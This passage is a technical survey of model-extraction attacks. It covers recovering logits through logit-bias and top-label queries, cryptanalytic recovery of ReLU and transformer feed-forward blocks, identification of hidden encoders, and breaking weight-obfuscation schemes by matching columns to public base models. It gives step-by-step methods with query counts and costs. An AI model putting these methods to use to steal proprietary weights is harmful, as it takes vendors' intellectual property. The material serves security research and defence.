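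The attack does limited practical harm to a fully hidden language model, since the adversary learns only the model's width and a small, unusable part of its weights. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend it to a second layer. The result matters more for partial release, because it shows that a secret projection layer on top of public layers would be cheap to steal from a service like OpenAI's in early 2024.

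### What providers changed

After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned, and Google also changed its service. These changes blocked the version of the attack that needs few queries, but an adversary who can still set a logit bias can run a version that needs more queries and no log-probabilities.

The adversary raises a token's bias until that token becomes the top answer. If a bias of 8 is enough and a bias of 6 isn't, the token's logit is between 6 and 8 below the top one, and each further query halves the range. Better versions of the attack change the bias of many tokens at once, so each answer shows that the top token's biased logit is higher than all the others. The table shows how the number of queries per logit varied in Carlini and colleagues' tests. Precision is the average number of binary digits on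 which the recovered and true values agreed.

| What the service returns | Queries per logit | Precision in bits |
|---|---|---|
| top five log-probabilities, affected by the bias | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| top log-probability, with a bias of only 0 or −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| top token only, simple search | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| top token only, best search | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Removing the log-probabilities therefore multiplied the number of queries by about 15. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that collecting enough outputs from a model like gpt-3.5-turbo to determine its signature would cost $512 with log-probabilities and $16,384 without. They based the second figure on 8 queries per token, although narrowing a range of 100 to a millionth by halving takes about 27. With the best search in the table, which is less precise, the cost would be about $7,600. A company that wanted the signature could afford any of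 these amounts.

The adversary has to do most of this work only once. After it has a full set of outputs, it can work out all the logits for a new prompt from about h of them, because those determine the rest. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses this to reconstruct hidden prompts. It describes OpenAI's service as still offering logit bias and the log-probability of the top token, which together reveal the log-probability of any token that the bias can raise to the top.

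Top tokens can reveal even a constant added to every logit, which softmax removes. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) exploit the way computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit format, the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at every power of two. A bias that pushes two logits past such a boundary can change which of them ranks first after rounding. For example, the logits (30, 28) and (29.875, 27.875) give identical probabilities, but adding a carefully chosen bias gives each pair a different top token.

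In tests on their own servers, Chen and Gong used this to recover the whole output layer of a very small language model, with a vocabulary of 512 tokens and a width of 64, up to the unknown matrix G. Each prompt took about 14,300 token choices, and the smaller runs used 96 prompts, or about 1.4 million choices in total. Only about 2% of the choices were used for the rounding trick, and the rest were used for the ordinary search for differences between logits. Those differences are all an adversary needs to reproduce the probabilities. A provider can suppress the rounding leak by subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias, but this leaves the differences exposed.

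### What commercial services expose in 2026

*Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) reports that major models no longer accept the queries that the original attack relied on. However, commercial services typically return log-probabilities for the top 5 or 20 tokens, according to *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026).

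Posts on OpenAI's developer forum suggest that access to log-probabilities and logit bias depends on the model. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a customer got the top 20 log-probabilities from GPT-4.1 nano. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, have not offered log-probabilities since o1-preview, according to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*. They also appear to reject logit bias. For the GPT-5 series, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". But in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a customer received log-probabilities from both models after turning reasoning off. These posts describe particular requests, and OpenAI could change the rules at any time.

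A list of 20 log-probabilities still gives the adversary a lot of information about a single answer. If the listed tokens have a combined probability of 98%, the adversary is unsure only about how the model divides the remaining 2% among the other tokens. The list can also reveal attributes of the input that the query didn't ask about. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that small classifiers trained on the top 20 logits could predict such attributes better than chance, sometimes after only 100 examples.

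Without a logit bias, the adversary cannot choose which tokens appear in the list. This is a serious obstacle when the whole model is hidden, because the low-rank attack compares the same tokens across many prompts. An adversary who holds the public layers has an easier task because it knows the hidden vector behind each list. Each list of 20 tokens therefore gives it 19 equations about the secret projection layer.

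Recovering the output layer this way would still take many prompts if the vocabulary is large. A layer the size of LLaMA 7B's has 131 million unknown weights, so the adversary would need at least 6.9 million prompts, compared with about 4,100 if the service returned every logit. The adversary would also have to find prompts that bring rare tokens into the top 20 often enough to recover their weights. But it could recover the weights for common tokens much sooner, and those tokens make up most of what a model writes.

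### What hard labels and plain text prevent

When a classifier returns only its top label, each query gives the adversary an inequality instead of an equation. In the two-score example above, if the first score is higher for embedding (1, 0), the adversary learns only that a₁ + b is greater than zero, where a₁ and b now stand for the first score's values minus the second's. Infinitely many weights satisfy that inequality. An adversary who could choose any embedding could search for the exact point where the label changes, but one who must submit text is limited to the embeddings that real sentences produce. Exact recovery from top labels alone has worked on small networks whose numeric inputs the adversary can adjust in very small steps.

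Seeing only the top label hardly hurts an adversary's ability to train a replica. *Thieves on Sesame Street!* repeated its attack using only top labels on three tasks, including BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. It used as many queries as the owner had training examples.

| Task | Original's accuracy | Replica's accuracy, from probabilities | Replica's accuracy, from top labels | Agreement, from probabilities | Agreement, from top labels |
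|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.1% | 91.4% | 91.3% | 94.9% | 94.2% |
| MNLI | 85.8% | 77.8% | 77.1% | 82.2% | 80.9% |
| BoolQ | 76.1% | 66.8% | 66.0% | 72.5% | 73.0% |

The SST-2 attack cost $62, and the MNLI attack would have cost an estimated $388. The BoolQ result is less informative, because always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%. The replica of the BoolQ model reached 72.7% with 50 times as many queries and full probabilities, at an estimated cost of $516. Switching to hard labels therefore protects a model's exact weights much more effectively than it protects the model's abilities.

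A language model that returns only text gives the adversary a hard label for every token. If customers can set a logit bias, the adversary can still recover the logits with the searches described above. If they can't, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method in 2024 for recovering the full output. Carlini and colleagues suggest that providers could replace the logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve one of the bias's main uses. They also warn that other settings, such as the temperature (which controls how randomly the model picks tokens), might leak logits over many queries.

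When outputs are randomly sampled, an adversary can estimate their probabilities by repeating a prompt and counting the answers, but this is slow. Estimating a probability of 10% to within about a tenth of a percentage point takes around 90,000 repetitions, and unlikely tokens may never appear at all. An adversary might learn a few probabilities this way, but it could hardly collect thousands of precise logits for thousands of prompts.

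Providers who want to keep returning scores could alter them slightly. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, which is 768 wide, appear to be 1,024 wide by adding small random components to its last layer. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* proposes changes to the logits that depend on a secret function of the model's hidden state. The same prompt should then produce the same change every time, so the adversary could not remove it by averaging repeated answers. Both methods are designed to mislead an adversary about the model's width. Neither would much hinder an adversary who trains a replica, since the altered scores must stay close to the real ones to be useful to customers.

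These restrictions work only if the vendor runs the last layer. Under SOLID, the customer's machine runs it, so the adversary gets all the logits for every query. A vendor who hides the last layer can decide what the customer sees, but Huang and colleagues found that hiding only that layer did little to stop copying. Hiding layers at both ends would avoid this conflict, but the customer's machine would still handle the vectors that pass between the public and hidden parts.

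## What the adversary sees where public and hidden layers meet

An adversary who controls the customer's machine can record the boundary activations and can often replace them. Neither is possible through an online service that only accepts and returns text.

### What each layout exposes

When the last layers are hidden, the public layers compute the vector that enters the hidden part. The adversary can skip the public layers and submit any vector there directly. The adversary then receives whatever output the vendor allows, such as logits or a top label.

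When the first layers are hidden, as in SOLID, the adversary sees the complete vector that leaves them for every token but has less choice of inputs. If the protected part accepts only text, each input is one of the tens of thousands of token vectors in the model's embedding table. Most exact attacks require changing an input vector slightly and observing the effect, which the adversary cannot do in this case. If the table is outside the protected hardware, the adversary can submit any vector, so a threat model for this layout should specify where the table is.

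When the middle layers are hidden, the adversary only has to learn those layers from pairs of their inputs and outputs. The size of the rest of the model makes no difference, so a single hidden layer in the middle of an 80-layer model is no harder to copy than the same layer on its own.

### Copying one layer

If the hidden block is a single linear map, the adversary can solve for it as it would for a hidden last layer. This is even easier if the adversary can set the block's input directly. An input of all zeros returns the bias, and an input with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere returns the bias plus the weights for that position. The adversary therefore needs d + 1 queries for a map with d inputs, or 4,097 if d is 4,096.

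The same attack works if the block ends in a ReLU. Each output is then either zero or the exact value of the linear map, so for each neuron the adversary keeps the inputs that gave a positive value and solves the same equations. If a neuron's output is positive for about half of all inputs, the adversary needs roughly twice as many queries.

The problem is harder when the block contains two linear maps with a non-linear step between them. The second map mixes the neurons' outputs, so the adversary sees only weighted sums of them. The feed-forward part of a transformer layer, which processes each token separately, has this form.

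Attention mixes tokens, and the proportions depend on the tokens themselves. An adversary who can set the block's input can still take it apart. If it sends a single token, softmax has only one score to work with and gives it a weight of 1, so attention reduces to a linear map V. If it sends two tokens, x₁ and x₂, the output for the second is

a·Vx₁ + (1 − a)·Vx₂.

The adversary already knows V, so it can calculate a. The definition of softmax then gives

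log( a / (1 − a) ) = x₂ᵀM(x₁ − x₂),

where M combines the two secret matrices that produce the scores. Each pair of tokens provides one linear equation in the entries of M.

This calculation covers a single attention head without normalisation or position information. Real layers add up the results of many heads, which the adversary would have to separate. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies how to recover attention weights in a "somewhat simplified setting". *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) considers several heads.

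### Finding where a neuron switches

Cryptanalytic extraction is a method of separating the mixed neurons in ReLU networks. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov introduced it for networks of any depth, arguing that recovering secret weights resembles recovering the key of a cipher.

As long as no neuron switches on or off, the output of a ReLU network is a linear function of its input. When a neuron switches, the slope changes abruptly. Suppose the hidden block computes

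f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 3) − max(0, x₁ − x₂).

The adversary searches along a line of inputs by repeatedly halving the interval, and finds that the slope of f changes at (2, 0.5). On one side of that point, the slopes of f in x₁ and x₂ are −1 and 1. On the other side, they are 0 and 3. The second neuron is active on both sides of the point, so its contribution cancels in the difference, (1, 2), which gives the first neuron's weights. The first neuron switches where x₁ + 2x₂ + b = 0, and substituting (2, 0.5) gives a bias b of −3.

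The adversary still doesn't know on which side of the boundary the neuron is active. A neuron with weights (−1, −2) and bias 3 would switch at the same inputs and change the slope by the same amount. The choice between the two is called the neuron's sign.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, describe how the attack works through a deep network:

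1. The adversary collects many inputs at which some neuron switches. These neurons can be in any layer.
2. It calculates a candidate set of weights from each input. Inputs that belong to the same neuron in the first layer give matching candidates, while those of deeper neurons rarely do, so the adversary keeps the largest groups.
3. It works out the sign of each neuron.
4. It now knows the first layer and can compute that layer's output for any input. It treats the second layer as the new first layer and repeats the process. At the end, it finds the last linear layer by solving equations.

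If the model's first layers are public, the adversary can skip these steps for them and begin at the first hidden layer. The adversary also starts from exact weights, whereas one who has to recover the early layers carries small errors into the later ones.

### From logits to top labels

The 2020 attack needed a manageable number of queries, but it found the signs by trying every combination. A layer of 16 neurons has 65,536 combinations, and one of 256 neurons has about 10⁷⁷. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) gives a method that avoids this search, so both the queries and the computing time grow only as a power of the network's size. The method compares how much the logits change on either side of a switching point. Only a neuron that is on passes a small change to later layers, so the logits usually change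 more on the side where the neuron is on.

An adversary who sees only the top label cannot measure slopes but can find inputs where the label changes. These inputs form a surface that bends wherever a neuron switches. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) uses these bends to recover weights in polynomial time. To find a neuron's sign, the attack follows the surface in both directions from a bend until a later neuron switches, and repeats this starting at 100 to 1,000 different bends.

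According to Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues had access to the secret weights when they tested this last step on trained networks. An updated version of their paper reports a complete attack from labels alone, but on an artificial network whose weights were chosen to be perpendicular to one another, which makes the signs much easier to find.

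Ito and colleagues find the signs from data that the adversary has already collected. A neuron's weights affect the direction of the surface only on the side where the neuron is on, so the adversary compares the directions on the two sides of about 50 bends. In a trained network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, this method gave the right sign for 506 of 510 neurons. The older method, given the same 50 bends per neuron, was right for 337. Both tests used noise-free data about the earlier layers.

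They then ran the whole attack on small trained classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing images. The table compares the networks in these demonstrations.

| Attack | What the adversary sees | Network | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | logits | fully connected, about the size of a simple digit classifier | polynomial queries, exponential time |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | logits | 8 hidden layers of 256 neurons, 1.2 million weights | polynomial queries and time |
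| Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, updated version | top label | 3 hidden layers of 32 neurons, artificial weights | polynomial time |
| Ito and colleagues | top label | 4 hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained | 5.3 billion queries |
| Ito and colleagues | top label | 6 hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained | 106 billion queries |

Ito and colleagues' networks have only about 14,000 weights each. Finding bends took almost all the queries, about 265,000 per bend. The copies agreed with the originals on 98.5% to 100% of random noise inputs, but agreement on real images could be different.

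All these attacks assume a fully connected ReLU network, high-precision arithmetic and an adversary who can submit any numbers as input. Most also assume the adversary knows the architecture, although Shen and colleagues recovered the number and width of the layers during the attack. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

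Ito and colleagues also describe two problems that get worse with depth. First, if a neuron in one layer is never on when a neuron in the next layer switches, the switching points contain no information about the weight that connects them. Second, a neuron that is on for every input never switches. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), proposed recovering such a neuron from its effect on the next layer.

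An adversary who can set the boundary activations avoids much of this trouble in the first hidden layer, because they can make any entry of that layer's input vector positive. Vendors therefore can't reliably estimate how hard it is to attack a network's last few layers from how hard it is to attack the complete network.

### What theory says about exact recovery

Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, prove that an adversary who sees the raw output can recover almost any ReLU network with one hidden layer. If the layer has d inputs and d₁ neurons, the number of queries is at most proportional to

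d₁d + d₁ log(1/δ).

δ measures how far the weights are from special cases, such as two neurons that switch at almost the same inputs. Adding a tiny random number to each weight almost certainly avoids these cases.

They also avoid searching for each neuron's sign. For any number z, z = max(0, z) − max(0, −z), so a neuron with the wrong sign differs from the right one only by a linear function. The adversary can recover the neurons with arbitrary signs and add one linear correction at the end.

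The theorem needs two further conditions for networks with two hidden layers, which Daniely and Granot call three-layer networks because they count the output layer. The first hidden layer must have no more neurons than the network has inputs, and any change in a first-layer neuron's output must affect the final output. Otherwise, the second layer could hide the point at which a first-layer neuron switches. Most networks meet the second condition if their second hidden layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first.

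If the six-layer network in the table had five public hidden layers and returned logits, the adversary would have to recover just one hidden layer with 16 inputs and 16 neurons. Since d₁d would be 256, thousands of queries would probably be enough, compared with 106 billion for the fully hidden network. Part of that reduction comes from seeing logits instead of top labels.

Such a guarantee is unlikely to hold for all deeper networks. When a and b are 0 or 1, max(0, a + b − 1) equals 1 only if both are 1, so it computes a logical AND, and 1 − a computes a logical NOT. A deep enough ReLU network can therefore compute any digital circuit, including a cipher with its secret key built into the weights. An adversary who could efficiently copy every such network using only inputs of zeros and ones could also break the cipher.

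This argument rules out a method that always works, but it is weak evidence about trained models, which nobody designed to resist analysis. An adversary who can submit fractions might also learn more from the cipher network than one limited to zeros and ones. The polynomial-time attacks on deeper networks don't contradict the argument, because they rely on regularities that held in the networks used to test them.

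### Attacks on transformer blocks

The ReLU attacks do not carry over directly to current language models because most use smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU, whose slopes change gradually, leaving no abrupt switches to find. Two papers from August 2026 use the curvature of the output instead, and both recover the feed-forward part of a transformer layer in isolation.

Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, attack small image classifiers whose feed-forward blocks take in 64 numbers and have 128 hidden neurons. The adversary changes the block's input in small steps and measures how the slopes of the output change. For each output, this gives a matrix of the form

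H = γ₁u₁u₁ᵀ + γ₂u₂u₂ᵀ + … + γₘuₘuₘᵀ,

where uⱼ is the direction of neuron j's weights and m is the number of neurons. Different outputs have different coefficients γ but share the same directions, so the adversary can look for the one set of directions that explains them all.

Measuring these matrices takes 2d² + 1 queries for a block with d inputs, or 8,193 when d is 64. The average alignment between the recovered and true directions was 0.92 with GELU and 0.94 with SiLU, where 1 would be perfect. Hasan and Vassilev then fitted the remaining weights with further queries and put the copied block into the original classifier, which gave the same answer as before on more than 92% of images. By the same formula, a block with 4,096 inputs would need about 34 million queries for the first step.

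Many language models use a more complicated block, the gated linear unit, which multiplies the outputs of two linear maps:

y = W_o( σ(W_g x) ⊙ (W_u x) ).

Here σ is the smooth function and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, use curvature to find the directions of the weights in W_g, then compare the block's outputs for x and −x. The difference between the two outputs doesn't depend on the signs of those directions, so the adversary can use it to find the sizes of the weights, then use the sum of the outputs to find the signs.

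Researchers recovered blocks from six layers of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight language model. Each block had 1,024 inputs and 3,072 hidden units. The median error was below 0.001%, but they recovered only 128 of the 1,024 outputs. The complete procedure took about 28 million queries for three of the layers. For one block of Gemma-3-1B, they recovered every input and output, with a median error of 0.49%.

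These blocks ran in 64-bit arithmetic, which is far more precise than what models normally use. In four tests at lower precision, median errors ranged from 0.31% to 4.63%, and no copy reproduced every stored weight. Rounding therefore makes it harder to copy the weights exactly, but the adversary can still approximate them closely.

Shi and Fu's method requires the adversary to choose the exact vector that enters the block and read the exact vector that leaves it. They point out that this is not an attack on a commercial service, since nobody knows how to work out the block's output vector from a complete model's answers. But a partial release that hides only a feed-forward block in the middle would give the adversary both vectors. Hasan and Vassilev mention models split between machines as a case in which such access could arise.

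None of these attacks recovers a complete transformer layer, with its attention and normalisation steps, or several layers in a row. Hasan and Vassilev's adversary submits vectors after normalisation, because the normalisation step's own curvature would mix with the block's. A vendor who hides whole layers is therefore better protected against the known attacks than one who hides only feed-forward blocks, though there is no proof that this advantage will last.

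### Concealing the boundary activations

Hasan and Vassilev found that adding noise to the vectors that leave the hidden part, or rounding them, greatly reduced recovery as long as the adversary kept its original step size. When the adversary took larger steps, average alignment returned to 0.92 with rounding and 0.91 with noise. The error in a curvature measurement has one part that grows with h² and another that grows with τ/h², where h is the step size and τ the amount of disturbance, so larger steps reduce the error that the disturbance causes. The vendor could add more noise, but the public layers have to work with the same disturbed vectors.

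Masking hides the activations much more thoroughly, and provably so when the masks are fresh, but it also hides them from the honest customer, who needs them for fine-tuning. For a public linear layer y = Wx with activation x, the update to W is proportional to e·xᵀ, where e measures how the error depends on y. With only the masked vector x + r, the customer gets e·xᵀ + e·rᵀ. The TEE would have to compute and subtract the second term, which takes as many multiplications as the update itself. Small add-ons such as LoRA have the same problem because they also take x as input.

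A customer can run a masked model, but can fine-tune it only if the TEE or the vendor does much of the computation. Huang and colleagues leave the activations visible in SOLID, so its customers can train the public layers with ordinary software.

Fine-tuning can also require the hidden part to return gradients along with activations. If the last layers are hidden, a customer who trains the layers before them needs the gradients of the error, which measure how it changes with each number in the boundary vector. In a ReLU block, the gradient of an output gives all d slopes at once, whereas an adversary without gradients needs d + 1 queries to measure them. Neither Shi and Fu nor Hasan and Vassilev give their adversaries gradients, so a customer who fine-tunes such a model has more access than their attacks assume.

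Hiding the first layers avoids this leak, because everything the customer trains comes after them. A vendor who hides a middle block can avoid it too by letting customers train only the layers after that block, but this means freezing all the earlier layers.

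## What the adversary knows from the architecture and from public base models

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Kerckhoffs's principle is to assume that the adversary knows the whole design and lacks only the key. A key is easier to protect than a design because it is short and easy to change, while many people have to know the design and replacing it after a leak is slow.

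For a partially released model, the principle means assuming that the adversary knows the architecture, which layers are hidden and any scrambling method. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption. Its adversary knows the architecture, the public base model and the full description of the protection scheme, but not the private weights, the fine-tuning data or the secret numbers that scramble the weights.

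The hidden weights are then the key, but a poor one compared with a cipher's key, which is random and unrelated to anything public. The weights come from training, and if the vendor fine-tuned a published model, they are close to weights that anyone can download.

Obfuscated weights have a random key, such as the secret order in which the vendor shuffled them, but the public base model gives the adversary an approximate copy of the weights that key protects. Cryptographers expect a modern cipher to stay secure even when the adversary has some messages in both plain and encrypted form, but several schemes for obfuscating weights fail even though the adversary's plain copy is only approximate.

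### Finding out what the vendor did not announce

An adversary can work out much of the architecture from the parts it holds. Public layers reveal the size of the boundary activations, because each layer's output must match the input size of the next. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* that when the weights are obfuscated, the matrix dimensions and the operations on the graphics processor still narrow the search to public models with the same structure. For example, BERT-base and the smallest GPT-2 both have 12 blocks and use vectors of 768 numbers, but an adversary can tell them apart by the number of large weight matrices in each block. BERT-base has six, while GPT-2 has four because it merges three of the attention matrices into one. Even when every layer is hidden, an adversary can sometimes work out the model's width from its logits.

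If the vendor hides the first layers, the adversary cannot compare them directly with published models. *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) shows how to identify a hidden public encoder from a service's answers. Its main targets are image services that run each picture through a frozen public encoder and pass the embedding to a small private classifier. The adversary has a list of encoders that the service might use and can query each one.

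The attack relies on the fact that two very different pictures can have almost the same embedding under one encoder but not under another:

1. The adversary picks ten ordinary photographs.
2. For each candidate encoder and each photograph, it makes five images. Each starts as random noise, and the adversary adjusts the pixels until the candidate gives the image nearly the same embedding as the photograph.
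3. It sends the photographs and the adjusted images to the service. If the service uses that candidate, its classifier receives nearly the same embedding for both and will often give the same answer.
4. It counts how many of a candidate's 50 images match. It names a candidate only if that candidate alone scores more than 1.7 standard deviations above the average.

Fu and colleagues tested the attack on 18 services, one for each combination of six encoders and three tasks. It identified the right encoder for 16 of them and gave no answer for the other two. The evidence was much stronger in some cases than in others. For one service, 26 of the right encoder's 50 images matched, compared with at most one for any other candidate. For another, only one of the right encoder's images matched, which was enough because no other candidate had any matches.

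When Fu and colleagues removed the right encoder from the list of candidates, the attack produced a false match in one of six cases, although they claim in their introduction that this never happens. They estimate the cost at about $100 per candidate, for a million queries to the candidate encoder. The service receives only 310 queries when there are six candidates, so its owner might not notice the attack. An adversary who can download the encoders could adjust the images without paying for queries.

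They also measured how much knowing which encoder the service uses helps an adversary copy it. The table shows how often replicas agreed with a service built on ResNet-50 after being trained on the service's answers to 50,000 images.

| Replica built on | CIFAR-10, from logits | CIFAR-10, from top labels | Food-101, from logits | Food-101, from top labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the service's own encoder | 98.2% | 92.8% | 76.4% | 54.7% |
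| a different public encoder | 73.7% | 69.1% | 24.1% | 20.5% |
| no encoder, trained from scratch | 19.4% | 15.8% | 2.5% | 3.7% |

The different encoder was CLIP ViT-L/14, a much larger network than ResNet-50, so choosing the right encoder mattered more than its size. On a third task, reading house numbers, the replica with the wrong encoder did worse than the one trained from scratch.

All the encoders behind these classifiers were frozen. The adjusted images depend on the encoder's exact behaviour, so the attack might work less well if the vendor had fine-tuned the encoder.

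### Why scrambled columns are easy to recognise

Designers of obfuscated weights hope that the scrambled numbers are useless without the key. *MirageNet* (2026) explicitly assumes that an adversary who sees everything on the graphics processor still has to attack the model as a black box. A simple test seems to confirm this. Replicas that Zhou and colleagues built directly on scrambled weights averaged about 40% accuracy, while an adversary who ignored those weights and fine-tuned the public base model reached 62.5%.

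The test doesn't measure what the adversary can learn by comparing the scrambled weights with the base model. Each column of a weight matrix holds the weights that produce one output number. Many schemes shuffle the columns into a secret order, multiply each by a secret number, or do both. The protected hardware can undo these changes with little computation by reordering and dividing the outputs.

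Suppose the secret matrix has a column (3, 4). The scheme doubles it to (6, 8) and moves it to another position. In the public base model, the same column was (2.9, 4.1), because fine-tuning changed it only slightly. The cosine of the angle between two columns measures how closely their directions agree, and a value of 1 means that they point the same way:

cos = (6 × 2.9 + 8 × 4.1) / (10 × 5.022) ≈ 0.9996.

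Doubling a column changes its length but not its direction, so (6, 8) has the same cosine with any base-model column as (3, 4) would. Moving the column to another position changes neither its length nor its direction. The adversary compares (6, 8) with every column of the base model and finds the match. It can then divide the length of (6, 8), which is 10, by the length of the matching column, which is 5.022, to estimate the secret multiplier as about 1.99. Dividing (6, 8) by this estimate gives roughly (3.01, 4.02), which is closer to the secret column than the base model's version was.

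The cosine of two random columns of 768 numbers is usually within a few hundredths of zero, so the right match is easy to identify, whereas unrelated columns of only two numbers could match by accident. The adversary can place each column separately, so it doesn't have to search through the roughly 10¹⁸⁸⁴ possible orders of a matrix with 768 columns.

*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) turned this into an attack called ArrowMatch. The attack uses the columns' directions to find their secret order, then trains on the model's answers to correct their lengths. Liu and colleagues report that it exposed the same weakness in five widely used schemes. These schemes relied on the adversary being unable to tell which column was which, but the adversary can work this out using the public base model.

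### Hiding the directions with a mask

Adding an independent random number to every weight would hide the directions. But the protected hardware would then have to multiply each input by the whole mask to correct the output, which takes as much work as running the layer itself. Designers therefore build the mask from a few vectors. For a 768-by-768 matrix and a mask built from two pairs of vectors, the correction takes 3,072 multiplications per token, compared with 589,824 for a full mask.

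In *LoRO*, Xiong, Sun and colleagues (2025) use a mask of this kind, which changes every weight but comes from a small number of secret vectors. In their tests, model stealing reached 0.94 times the accuracy of the baseline, presumably an attack on a fully hidden model, compared with at least 3.37 times under earlier schemes. They also report that LoRO made the model 1.49 times slower, while running everything in protected hardware made it 112 times slower.

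ArrowCloak, which Wang and colleagues designed to resist their own attack, adds a different multiple of one shared vector v to each column:

w̄ᵢ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv,

where wᵢ is the secret column and pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers. It then shuffles the columns. On a processor with SGX, Wang and colleagues cut the total overhead by a factor of 2.83 compared with shielding the whole model.

In the example above, let v be (2, −1). ArrowCloak doubles (3, 4) to (6, 8), adds five times v, and gets (16, 3). The cosine with (2.9, 4.1) falls to 0.72, so ArrowMatch no longer has a reliable signal. Liu and colleagues report that ArrowCloak reduced ArrowMatch's success almost to that of an attack on a fully hidden model.

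### How low-rank structure gives the mask away

In August 2026, Liu and colleagues broke ArrowCloak by analysing all the columns together. Every column contains some multiple of v. These multiples have to be large to hide the columns' directions, so the columns differ from one another far more along v than in any other direction. A singular value decomposition can therefore easily find v from the exposed weights alone. Across three models, the estimate was always within 0.032 degrees of v.

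Once the adversary knows the direction of v, it can ignore that direction and compare what remains. In the example, the direction perpendicular to (2, −1) is (1, 2). The dot product of (1, 2) with (16, 3) is 16 + 2 × 3 = 22, and its dot product with (6, 8) is 6 + 2 × 8 = 22, so the mask has no effect. This leaves only one number in the example, which is too little to identify a column, but a column of 768 numbers still has 767 dimensions left.

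The adversary then finds the one-to-one matching between exposed columns and base columns that gives the highest total cosine similarity. For each pair, it estimates the multiplier and the amount of mask by least squares, subtracts the mask and divides by the multiplier. The result comes from the vendor's own column, so it keeps most of what private fine-tuning added. The attack sends no queries and took 11.5 seconds on BERT-base.

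| Model and task | Columns matched | Original's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 images | 99.95% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 94.4% |
| BERT-base, film reviews | 100% | 91.6% | 91.9% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2, film reviews | 100% | 90.8% | 91.1% | 97.9% |

The attack also matched at least 99.92% of the columns in an image-segmentation model and two image generators. The copied generators kept the main subject of each picture but changed some details.

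ArrowCloak failed because it disrupted comparisons between individual columns but left a pattern across the whole matrix. Wang and colleagues did not underestimate what the adversary knows, since they had already assumed that the adversary holds the exact public base model.

They had also argued that recovering the weights was as hard as Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem on which much of modern cryptography relies. In LWE, the solver receives a random matrix A and a vector b = As + e modulo q, where e is a vector of small random errors, and has to find the secret s. ArrowCloak satisfies an equation that looks similar:

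W_base = W_exposed T + (W_base − W_secret),

where T undoes the scrambling and the changes from fine-tuning take the place of the errors.

Liu and colleagues object that the argument runs in the wrong direction. A hard problem can have easy cases. Factoring large numbers is hard, for example, but factoring 15 is easy. A proof that ArrowCloak is hard to break would have to show that any method of breaking it could also solve LWE. In addition, the exposed weights are not random, the "errors" depend on the same secret weights, and rounding the equation to whole numbers introduces a scaling factor on only one side.

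Wang and colleagues had supported their claim by testing whether the changes from fine-tuning looked like LWE errors. All 73 protected matrices in BERT-base passed these tests, but the attack still recovered every column's position.

ArrowCloak could use more mask vectors. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT-base, with the following results. The last column compares the arithmetic needed to remove the mask with the arithmetic needed to run all the protected multiplications inside the TEE.

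| Mask vectors | Columns matched | Copy's agreement with the original | Work in the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.1% | 100% |

The adversary can still match columns outside the masked directions, but within those directions it cannot separate the secret weights from the mask. With enough masking to make the adversary's copy no better than guessing, the vendor saves no computation by using the graphics processor.

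### One formula for many schemes

In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues showed that seven published schemes change the weights in ways that fit a single formula:

W_exposed = (W + S + L) D Π.

S changes a small share of the weights, L is a mask built from a few vectors, D multiplies each column by a number, and Π shuffles the columns. Most schemes use only one of these operations.

A designer who stacks more of these operations still gets a result that fits the general formula. Two shuffles in a row amount to one shuffle. Scaling the columns before a shuffle is equivalent to scaling them afterwards with the multipliers reordered. A mask built from a few vectors is still built from a few vectors after scaling or shuffling. An attack on the general formula therefore applies to every combination of these operations.

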